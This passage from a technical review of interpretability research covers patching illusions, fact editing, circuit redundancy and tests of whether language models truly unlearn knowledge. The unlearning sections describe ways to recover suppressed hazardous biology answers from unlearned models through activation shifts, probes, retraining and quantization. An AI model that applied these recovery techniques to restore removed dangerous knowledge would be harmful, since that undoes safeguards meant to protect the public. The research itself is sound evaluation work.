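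MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for such a pathway in the task where GPT-2 chooses between two names. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. Each was trained so that patching along it would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

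| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is what the output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, it is what the name-mover heads cannot use to determine where to attend. The residual-stream direction still works without its disconnected part, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP activation even slightly favours the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect depends little on what the MLP has learned.

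They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole activation. They also showed that a similar intervention on one direction in layers 20 to 35 closely approximates a ROME edit, but has almost no effect without its disconnected part, with rewrite scores below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by opening a pathway that the unedited model does not use, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers.

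### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information, and they see no reason why a layer's activations shouldn't vary along directions that later weights ignore.

They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the small network, the obviously genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), which picks out h₃. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. However, the definition of subspace patching requires a unit vector, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to unit length brings the output back to 5. With rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the test, because the network has only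 one output and the connected parts of both directions lie along the same line. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. Patching the trained direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a steady 46.7% shift from one component matters, because a few such components together would change the answer. In their experiment on facts, they had trained each direction on a single pair. Such a direction may only produce the other prompt's answer, and it probably would not work for any other fact.

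The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 carries the position of the names. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, patching a trained direction produced the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% of the time in that layer's MLP. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, though they consider this less likely. Either way, the MLP as a whole contributes little to the task in the intact model, even though a patch along one direction succeeded.

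### Which claims about location survive

The best-supported claim is that, on average, early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token help assemble facts about the subject in GPT-style models. Restoration, the test with held MLP outputs, and the zeroing of whole groups of layers all support this claim. Hase and colleagues also accept it, and they note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. The claim does not extend unchanged to Qwen-based models, and it does not establish which layer holds a particular fact. A successful edit also does not show that the edited layer held the fact before.

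The location of an edit may still affect how well it lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared editing locations found by tracing against editing MLPs that appear to look up the fact. To find these MLPs for facts about athletes' sports, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that influence the answer through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with the same number of trainable parameters for each method.

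Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better both when the experimenters asked about the facts in multiple-choice form and when they retrained the model on the original answers to half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Edits at the locations found by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, in line with Hase and colleagues' results. Guo and colleagues suggest that methods based only on the output favour the components that extract an answer, and they found that edits guided by such methods changed these components more than the lookup MLPs. The original fact could then remain in the residual stream, where a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

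## Testing whether a model has unlearned something

Editing replaces a fact with another one. Unlearning aims to leave nothing in its place: it changes a model's weights so that the model loses some knowledge, such as a person's private details or information that could help someone build a weapon, and keeps the rest. Whether it has worked depends on what counts as removal, and researchers use three standards:

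- The model no longer gives the answer, however someone words the question.
- Nobody can read the answer from the model's activations.
- The answer does not return quickly when someone trains the model further.

The standards for activations and further training are matters of degree. A better method of reading activations may find information that a simpler one missed (LEACE, for example, protects only against linear classifiers), and any model will learn a fact with enough training on it.

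### How three unlearning methods work

*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) compared three versions of Zephyr-7B-beta that were meant to have unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology. Zephyr-7B-beta is a chat model with 32 blocks, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes what the network computes when the unwanted topic comes up. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU's two training goals, which are to disturb the activations for texts on that topic and to keep the activations for other texts close to their original values. The disturbance pushes activations towards random vectors, so later blocks receive something like noise. In the Zephyr version, only blocks 6 to 8 differ from the original model.

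ELM (erasure of language memory) also changes only a few blocks, 5 to 8 in this version. It trains the model to continue a text on the topic as if the writer knew nothing about it, so that the output is fluent but uninformed rather than noise.

SimNPO derives from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version that treats the unwanted answers as rejected ones and compares the model being trained with the original model. SimNPO simplifies NPO by dropping this comparison. All of these methods train on the output probabilities and don't specify how the network should lower them. SimNPO could also change weights in every block of Zephyr.

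### Putting original blocks back

Sharma and Trivedi tested the models on WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an expected accuracy of 0.25. The original model scored 0.650. They then swapped blocks between the original and unlearned models in both directions.

| Method | After unlearning | Original blocks put into the unlearned model | Unlearned blocks put into the original model |
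|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.303 | 0.63 (block 6 alone) | 0.30 (blocks 6–8) |
| ELM | 0.242 | 0.64 (blocks 7–8) | 0.24 (blocks 6–8) |
| SimNPO | 0.460 | 0.55 (best single block) | 0.57 (best eight blocks) |

Judged by outputs, ELM succeeded on these questions and RMU nearly did, while the SimNPO model kept about half of its above-chance accuracy. Restoring one original block undid almost all of RMU's effect. Block 7 worked as well as block 6, raising accuracy to 0.62, but block 8 raised it only to 0.47.

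SimNPO's change was harder to locate. Groups of eight original blocks restored 0.62 to 0.64, and Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the change spreads over roughly eight to ten blocks. But the best group of four also restored 0.62, so undoing the change takes fewer blocks than producing it.

A restored block might reveal knowledge that the unlearned model still had, or it might supply that knowledge itself. Sharma and Trivedi investigated this with activation stitching, which copies the original model's residual stream at one layer into the unlearned model, at every token position, and then runs the unlearned model's remaining blocks. Stitching at layer 6 raised the RMU model's accuracy to 0.632, even though two of its three edited blocks still ran after the stitch.

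They then gave the original model the same questions with the answer options in a different order. The stitched model chose the letter that was right for the reordered question 60.6% of the time, and the letter that was right for the version it was given 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the original model's activations carry the answer into the stitched model.

This conclusion is too strong. Stitching replaces the activations at every position, so the later blocks lose all access to their own version of the question and can only answer the reordered one. This would be true whether the copied activations contained the answer or just an undisturbed representation of the question. The second seems more likely, because the original model has run fewer than a fifth of its blocks by layer 6. Copying only the last five positions left accuracy at 0.299, which suggests that the answer had not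 yet reached the end of the prompt.

Interventions that are too simple to contain the answers give better evidence of whether a model has unlearned something. Sharma and Trivedi added the same vector to one layer's activations on each of 891 questions. One fixed vector cannot hold the answers to hundreds of questions, even if it comes from the original model. Yet such a shift raised SimNPO's accuracy from 0.447 to 0.598 and RMU's from 0.310 to 0.552.

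Another intervention, built only from the unlearned model's own activations, raised RMU's accuracy to 0.489 and ELM's from 0.241 to 0.394. Random vectors had almost no effect. If the original model scores about 0.65 on these questions too, the intervention recovered about half of the accuracy lost with RMU and over a third of that lost with ELM. At least that much of the lost performance therefore depended on knowledge still in the unlearned weights.

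### Asking in a different way

The output standard is only as strict as the questions. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Besides direct questions, they asked questions that require a further step of reasoning. If a model has unlearned that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, for example, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. They measured

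forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

In Llama-3.1-8B, NPO removed 72% of the accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. RMU removed 22% on direct questions, 7% on questions that require applying a general rule to a case, and 88% on questions that require combining several conditions. The type of question that was hardest to suppress varied by method, so a test with only one type can make a method look much better or worse than it is.

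Some of these differences may have little to do with remaining knowledge. A model that has lost the fact could still guess Europe from the name Louis Joseph, because there are only a few continents. One method raised accuracy on backward-reasoning questions by 44%. Unlearning cannot have added the facts, so it must have changed how the model answers such questions.

Changing the language can also expose knowledge. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in one language, then made it unlearn some of them in the same language or another. After learning the facts in Turkish, the model gave answers with the right meaning to 99% of Turkish questions. Unlearning in Turkish lowered this to 4%, unlearning in English to 44%, and unlearning in Chinese only to 82%.

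### Reading the answer from the activations

The best evidence that unlearning can do more than silence the output comes from Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. Dingeto adapted a police technique in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among false ones, and a stronger reaction to the true detail suggests guilty knowledge. In a language model, the reaction is the activation x at the last token of each answer option. From questions that the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto computed a direction

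w = average of (x at the right option − mean x at the wrong options)

For a new question, the readout picks the option with the largest x·w as the one the model recognizes. When models had learned to hide answers they knew, it still picked the right option 85% to 93% of the time in most tests. For questions a model did not know, it was right about 30% to 40% of the time.

RMU lowered the readout's accuracy in Gemma-2-9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and to 0.38 after NPO, again close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. A control test on the unlearned Gemma gave 0.75, so the readout itself still worked. When Dingeto made Gemma unlearn only cybersecurity, the readout's accuracy fell to 0.34 for that topic but remained at 0.68 for biology.

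Dingeto classes this as erasure, which here means that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back while the weights stay the same. The definition doesn't rule out the knowledge returning through further training or through changes to the activations, such as the shifts that partly restored Zephyr's answers. Dingeto found the weakest erasure in Zephyr, where the readout fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after NPO. Sharma and Trivedi got a similar result in their RMU version of Zephyr, where a linear probe that judged each option separately reached 0.48.

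A low score may also mean that the information has taken a form that a single direction cannot capture. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful probe. At each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output matrix to generate the forgotten answers from the activations, using 80% of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing.

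With almost every method tested, the new matrices recovered more of the unlearned information at some layers than the model revealed in its own output. When asked what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, the NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model answered 2000, but a matrix trained on layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005, from both. On hazardous biology, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy (31%, against 42% for SimNPO and 43% for NPO), yet the new matrices recovered more from it than from the other two.

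The two readers have opposite weaknesses. Dingeto's direction can be fitted with ten questions, so it can hardly learn any biology from them, but it may miss information in another form. An output matrix, which has about 130 million adjustable numbers for Zephyr, can find more, but it can also learn from the training questions. In the tests with invented authors, each author has twenty questions, and training on the answers to sixteen may help the matrix answer the other four. Training the same matrix on a model that never knew the facts would show how much of the score comes from this learning.

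Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a silent output need not mean an empty hidden state. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if the output matrix turns movement along some direction into an equal change for every token, information stored along that direction cannot affect the output. More generally,

information in the output ≤ ε² × variance of the signal

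where ε measures how far the changes in the tokens' scores are from equal. Training can bring ε to zero by altering the output matrix alone, and the hidden state then keeps everything it had. The proof shows that such a model is possible. It doesn't show that any particular unlearning method produces one.

### Training the knowledge back

Retraining restores much of the lost performance after most unlearning methods. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), ELM reduced a small Gemma model's score on concepts such as Harry Potter to 15% of its original value, and retraining raised it to 85%. With RMU, the score fell to 22% and rose to 79% after retraining. The uncertainty for ELM's recovery was about 14 points, so the two methods may not really differ.

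Some of what a model can reproduce after retraining may be newly learned rather than recovered. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested how well models reproduced news articles after unlearning them. The original model scored 56.3. SimNPO lowered this to 13.9, but brief retraining on a few of the articles raised it to 78.9, which is 22.6 points above the original. At least those 22.6 points must come from new learning, and the score doesn't separate new learning from recovery in the rest of the rise. In the same test, NPO's score rose from 0.3 to 41.5.

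They also trained a model against their own readers to make the forgotten text hard to recover from its activations. After the same retraining, this model scored 26.8. In this case, the model with less readable activations also relearned more slowly, but readability and relearning speed are still different standards.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, looked for the remaining knowledge at the very start of the network. Most methods that erase a concept change the MLPs and leave the token embeddings alone. Their method, EMBER, works on the embeddings in three steps:

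1. Break each embedding down into a sum of directions, each shared by a small group of tokens.
2. Find the directions that belong mostly to tokens from texts about the concept, and let a language model check that the tokens fit.
3. Subtract those directions from the affected embeddings and leave the rest of each embedding unchanged.

They tested it on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84% before unlearning. CRISP and SNMF are other methods that target the MLPs.

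| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29% | 35% |

RMU scored almost the same with and without EMBER at first, but retraining revealed a 23-point gap that multiple-choice questions alone would not have shown.

The gap could mean that the embeddings hold part of the knowledge. EMBER alone, which changed at most 174 of Llama's roughly 128,000 embeddings, lowered accuracy from 84% to 46%, while adding random noise to the same embeddings lowered it only to 77%. But if the model no longer recognizes a name, later layers lose the input they need to retrieve facts about it, even if they still store all those facts. After EMBER and SNMF erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still answered a question about Prince Harry but requested more context when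 asked for the main character in Harry Potter. It could have responded this way because it had lost the name, the facts, or both.

### Spare copies or a blocked path

Knowledge can survive unlearning because the method missed some copies of it, or because the method left the knowledge mostly intact and only blocked its path to the output. Editing more places would help in the first case, but in the second it might only add more blocks.

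The block swaps in Zephyr don't distinguish redundant copies of the knowledge from a cumulative disturbance. Putting any one of RMU's edited blocks into the original model left accuracy at 0.64 to 0.66, and only all three together brought it down to 0.30. This would happen if each block held a copy of the knowledge and any one copy were enough, as in min(1, a + b + c). It would also happen if the edits caused a disturbance that built up over the three blocks and lowered accuracy only at full strength.

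The fixed shifts support the disturbance explanation, because moving the activations would not restore deleted copies. Blocks 6 to 8 also probably didn't hold all of the model's knowledge of biology, since facts in other models build up over many layers and RMU left 29 of Zephyr's blocks untouched. Shallow suppression therefore explains at least half of what Zephyr lost under RMU. The EMBER results suggest that something in the embeddings also helps the knowledge return, so both explanations may apply.

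The evidence for shallow suppression is strongest for gradient ascent and NPO. Qian and colleagues stored the unlearned weights at lower numerical precision, which adds no information about the facts. Across their three models, this restored 78% to 86% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed and 82% to 87% of those that NPO had suppressed. The likely reason is that these methods change each weight so little that rounding often gives it the same value as in the original model. For RMU, recovery ranged from 18% to 59%.

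SimNPO probably also suppresses knowledge without removing it, since one fixed shift closed about three quarters of its gap in Zephyr. Its suppression involves more blocks than RMU's, but a change can cover many blocks and still leave the knowledge in place.

Xiang and colleagues found much the same with direct preference optimization, which they used to train models to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. The unlearned model's activations stayed close to the original's in the early and middle layers but diverged in the later ones. To measure what remained, they trained a second copy of the model to unlearn different authors, then used the resulting change in activations to counteract the unlearning in the first. This restored about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The correction was derived from unlearning other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing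 facts. These percentages are upper limits, however, because the researchers tuned the correction's strength on the forgotten questions.

The evidence for ELM is mixed. The intervention on its own activations recovered over a third of the loss in Zephyr, which suggests that part of the knowledge was suppressed. The rest may have been removed, or suppressed in a way that one fixed change cannot undo.

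Very small networks show what removal looks like when researchers can inspect all the knowledge directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfies any of several logical clauses, such as "A and B and C and D". The weights of the first layer spell out the clauses, so the researchers could measure how much of a clause's code remained after unlearning. They compared three methods:

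- Gradient ascent.
- Subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights that results from training a model further on the unwanted clause.
- Distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one on data that leave out the unwanted clause.

In the table, a change of 0 means the code's direction did not change, and 1 means the new code is unrelated to the old one. A clause counts as recovered when the network detects it in 80% of cases.

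| Method | Change in the code | Median training on the clause until recovery | Recovered by training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 or less | 7 epochs | 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.017 or less | 10 epochs | 83% of runs |
| Distillation | About 1 | 17 epochs | Never |

Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the networks from detecting the clause but left its code almost unchanged; only distillation replaced the code. After gradient ascent or task vectors, training on unrelated clauses often restored detection because it moved the weights in nearly the opposite direction to unlearning. Suppression can therefore be shallow even without spare copies of the information.

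Distillation also exposes a weakness in retraining tests. When Kodama and colleagues trained the distilled networks on all the clauses together, including the missing one, none recovered it within 60 epochs. They suggest that the new code could not easily accommodate another clause. A model may therefore be slow to relearn something either because it has lost the knowledge or because it has become hard to train.

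## What an ablation without effect shows, and which tests find redundancy

Kodama and colleagues could read from the weights of their small networks what each one still contained. In a language model, researchers have to change a part to learn what it does, and often the output hardly changes. This result supports only the claim that the output does not depend on that part while everything else is in place. The part may be idle, or it may be one of several that can each perform the same function.

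### Causes that a single deletion misses

The trouble starts with what counts as a cause, as Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues. Most interpretability experiments rely on a definition that the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973, by which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. An ablation tests exactly this. The definition works badly when more than one cause is sufficient, which can happen in two ways:

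- In overdetermination, the causes act together. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and both stones hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's stone and also without Billy's, so by this test neither stone broke it.
- In preemption, one cause acts first and leaves the other nothing to do. Suzy's stone breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy had missed, Billy's stone would have broken it.

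Mueller classes GPT-2's backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and thinks ordinary ablation would find the first cause but not the backup. In the bottle example, ablation finds neither, because the bottle breaks whichever stone we remove. In a transformer, deleting the first cause changes the output only to the extent that the backup fails to compensate. Deleting GPT-2's name-mover heads hardly changed the output, and Wang and colleagues had found those heads by measuring their direct effects.

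A part can also control something the output depends on without the output depending on the part itself. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. One unit in the circuit promoted the next number, but nothing in the circuit led to it, because the circuit included only parts with a noticeable effect on the output. Mueller then measured effects on that unit's activity instead and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. So when an ablation doesn't change the output, an experimenter can still learn something by measuring its effect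 on the next component.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same output usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. But whether they look additive depends on the measure. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the right answer's lead and the rest of the model subtracts 2, for a lead of 4. Deleting one head leaves a lead of 1, and deleting both leaves −2. Measured in logits, the heads make ordinary additive contributions. If an experimenter records only whether the answer is right, they look like a case of overdetermination, because the answer stays right after either deletion but not after both. If the rest of the model subtracted 4 instead, deleting either head would make the answer wrong, and the heads would seem to work only together. Additive evidence with a large lead may also explain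 why the choice model Laya kept about 90% accuracy when either its options' names or their descriptions were removed.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a circuit by how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table shows two inputs, both 1 in the intact network and both 0 in the damaged one.

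| Gate | Output | Remove one input | Remove both | Restore one in the damaged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | min(a, b) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | min(1, a + b) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Removing inputs one at a time therefore misses OR gates, and restoring them one at a time, as causal tracing does, misses AND gates. Both tests find ADDER gates.

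Most automated searches for circuits rely on removal. A greedy search tests connections in turn and permanently drops each one whose removal makes no difference. At an OR gate, where either of two connections is enough, it drops the first one it tests and keeps the other, so the order of testing decides which one the circuit includes. Methods that use gradients estimate each connection's effect with all the others in place, so they miss both.

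A circuit found this way can reproduce the model's behaviour and still be incomplete. Chen and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it gives the model's output by itself, and complete if removing it makes the model lose the behaviour. In their toy example, two inputs feed an AND gate, two others feed an OR gate, and the network adds the two gates' values to give an output of 2. The smallest faithful circuit contains both AND inputs and one OR input. If we remove these three, the other OR input still produces an output of 1. The smallest complete circuit contains both OR inputs and one AND input, and by itself it produces only 1. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore leave out redundant copies.

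Chen and colleagues address this by running both tests, removal and restoration, and comparing the results. They label a connection AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. They then checked the labels in GPT-2 small on the names task by removing one or two connections into the same component. At AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. At OR gates, removing one did very little, and at ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one. On three tasks, removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by removal alone. The OR connections in the names task came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of spare copies, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

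The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the removal search keeps many more than the restoration search, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number from each search, a convenient choice that may not match the true proportions. The three gates also don't cover inputs that oppose each other, such as counterweights.

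An OR gate doesn't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, since the bottle breaks in both cases if at least one child throws. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to observe what the second component does before and after the first is removed. The difference matters for restoration tests, which normally put back the activation saved from the intact run. If a backup wrote nothing in that run, the experimenter puts back nothing and sees no effect. Restoration can find copies that were already active but can miss a dormant backup. Conditional co-ablation, which deletes the known heads first, can find one, and so can injecting high activations into inactive components, as Mueller suggests.

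### What the sign of a joint effect means

The interaction between two parts is the damage from ablating both minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. It narrows down how the parts are related. It is 1 for the OR gate in the table, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate.

If deleting two components together does more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone, that suggests one is a spare copy of the other. GPT-2's name-mover heads and their backups showed this pattern. A counterweight can produce it too. Suppose a head writes 3 and a counterweight responds with −2, so the output is 1. Deleting the head lowers the output by 1, since the counterweight then has nothing to respond to. Deleting only the counterweight raises the output by 2. The two separate effects add up to a rise of 1, but deleting both components lowers the output by 1, even though neither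 is a copy of the other. The rise from deleting only the counterweight distinguishes this case from redundancy.

Joint damage smaller than the sum has several possible causes:

- The parts may form a chain. If one head prepares what another reads, deleting either breaks the chain, and deleting both breaks it only once.
- The measure may be saturated. If accuracy is 90%, guessing gives 25% and each deletion alone brings accuracy down to 30%, the separate losses add up to 120 points, but the joint loss is unlikely to exceed 65.
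- The parts may oppose each other. If one writes 3 and the other −3, and the experimenter measures how far the output moves in either direction, deleting one moves it by 3 and deleting both leaves it where it was.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, interpret the sign the opposite way. They studied a small transformer that classifies whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collider, came from a top quark. Deleting two first-layer heads, L0H1 and L0H2, together lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while the losses from deleting each alone summed to 2.244. Rai and Ganguly call this pair the most strongly redundant in the model, reasoning that each head partly compensates for the loss of the other. But compensation makes the separate losses small, so the joint loss should exceed their sum.

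The sums that the paper lists for different pairs imply losses of about 1.512 for deleting L0H1 alone and 0.732 for deleting L0H2 alone. Deleting both heads therefore did less than half the damage of deleting L0H1 alone. Redundant copies can't explain this, because deleting a second copy never reduces the damage. Opposing effects could explain it, if L0H2's output causes errors in later layers whenever L0H1 is missing.

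A programming error is at least as likely. The paper tests four pairs of heads that share a layer, and in all four the joint loss equals the smaller of the two separate losses to within rounding. Real interactions are unlikely to produce that match four times, but it would always appear if the code switched the first head back on when it switched off a second one in the same layer. Such an error would not affect pairs in different layers, and for those the joint loss was never more than about 16% below the sum of the separate losses. L0H1 and L0H2 may well carry similar information, since their average outputs point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.92), but the joint deletion is not evidence for it.

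### Whether the experiment could have shown an effect

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a different programming error in existing code for deleting heads in GPT-2 small. The model passes the outputs of a layer's twelve heads through one matrix, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the matrix's output, which removed part of every head's contribution. Zeroing the intended head's slice of the matrix's input removes only that head. On a task of copying words from earlier in the text, the two versions gave almost unrelated results for the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

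Even a correct deletion can seem to have no effect if the measure is too insensitive to show it. GPT-2 small answered 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no deletion could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where a deletion can greatly reduce the model's confidence before any answer changes. On both tasks, deletions changed the log-probability of the right answer.

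Huang also tested whether the effects were larger than chance would produce. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts, then tested them on the other half. Deleting one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

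The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Deleting them hurt copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139 nats, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a rerun with more prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and 27% of random sets matched it. So GPT-2 needs these heads for copying, but it may need them just as much for other things. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, did show a clear difference. Huang used only zero ablation, which could account for some of the damage.

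An experimenter who finds that deleting a part has no effect should make this null result more convincing by showing that the same code and measure detect an effect from deleting a part already known to matter.

### Whether a circuit is the only one

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that each perform the names task with perfect accuracy, though only 4.1% of the elements in their union appear in both. This is a counterexample to an assumption often made in research on circuits, that a model performs each task by one mechanism, which a good enough search will find.

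If a task involved ten OR gates with two inputs each, a smallest faithful circuit would keep one input from each gate, so there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good circuits. A circuit that performs a task by itself is therefore evidence of one way to do it, and the intact model may be using several at once.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a group of neurons instead of comparing whole circuits. Each question required two steps. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires identifying Simba before reaching the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the intermediate name score higher than the right answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing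 the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. Four neurons were enough to change the answer from Scar to Simba in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. These alternatives are weak evidence of redundancy, because only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably and simple addition predicted most of the variation in the subsets' effects. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where its lead was larger. Additive contributions and a threshold would produce this pattern, since a few neurons are enough to overturn a small lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 logits after seeing some of the data, and chose the neurons partly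 for their individual effects, which would favour additive ones.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that a random control is not always enough. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had no effect. These neurons had almost the same activations on every question, so the model depended on their constant signal, and they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city. The random control did not reveal this, but the replacement test did, using values from similar inputs as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

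Li and Subramani also found low specificity in circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP layers. They tested six tasks, including addition, the names task and science questions, in five models. With one automated search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. For circuits built from single MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

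The coarse circuits were at least consistent across examples. Typically, 89% of the parts important for one example also mattered in at least half of the task's examples, compared with 4% for neurons. Many of the parts that the coarse circuits shared probably serve general purposes. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The search method affected which parts were in a circuit more than the task did. Coarse circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined parts, whereas circuits that the first method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

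Removing their neuron circuit for the names task left accuracy on that task unchanged. This is because attention heads do most of the computation for the task, at least in GPT-2, and a search among MLP neurons can't find them.

Removing a group of components together can show that they matter, even if removing each one alone has little effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used GPT-2 small's weights to estimate which heads can read each other's output, and found a group of 30 closely linked heads that included the model's five known induction heads. Fixing the outputs of all 30 at their average values reduced the model's ability to copy repeated sequences of random tokens by 94.7%. Fixing only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%, and fixing random groups of 30 heads from the same layers reduced it by 1.9%.

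Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which do almost nothing when deleted individually, contain redundant mechanisms. They may, but the 34 points they account for could also be the sum of 25 separate losses of about 1.4 points each. Some of these heads might also prepare information that the induction heads use. Deleting the 25 while keeping the other five would help test whether they are redundant. If they were only backups, the model would still copy normally.

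### Removing the rest in every combination

A common way to check a circuit is to delete everything outside it at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses a stricter test. It splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into thousands of simple pieces, of which about 205 matter at a typical token. Deleting any combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output the same.

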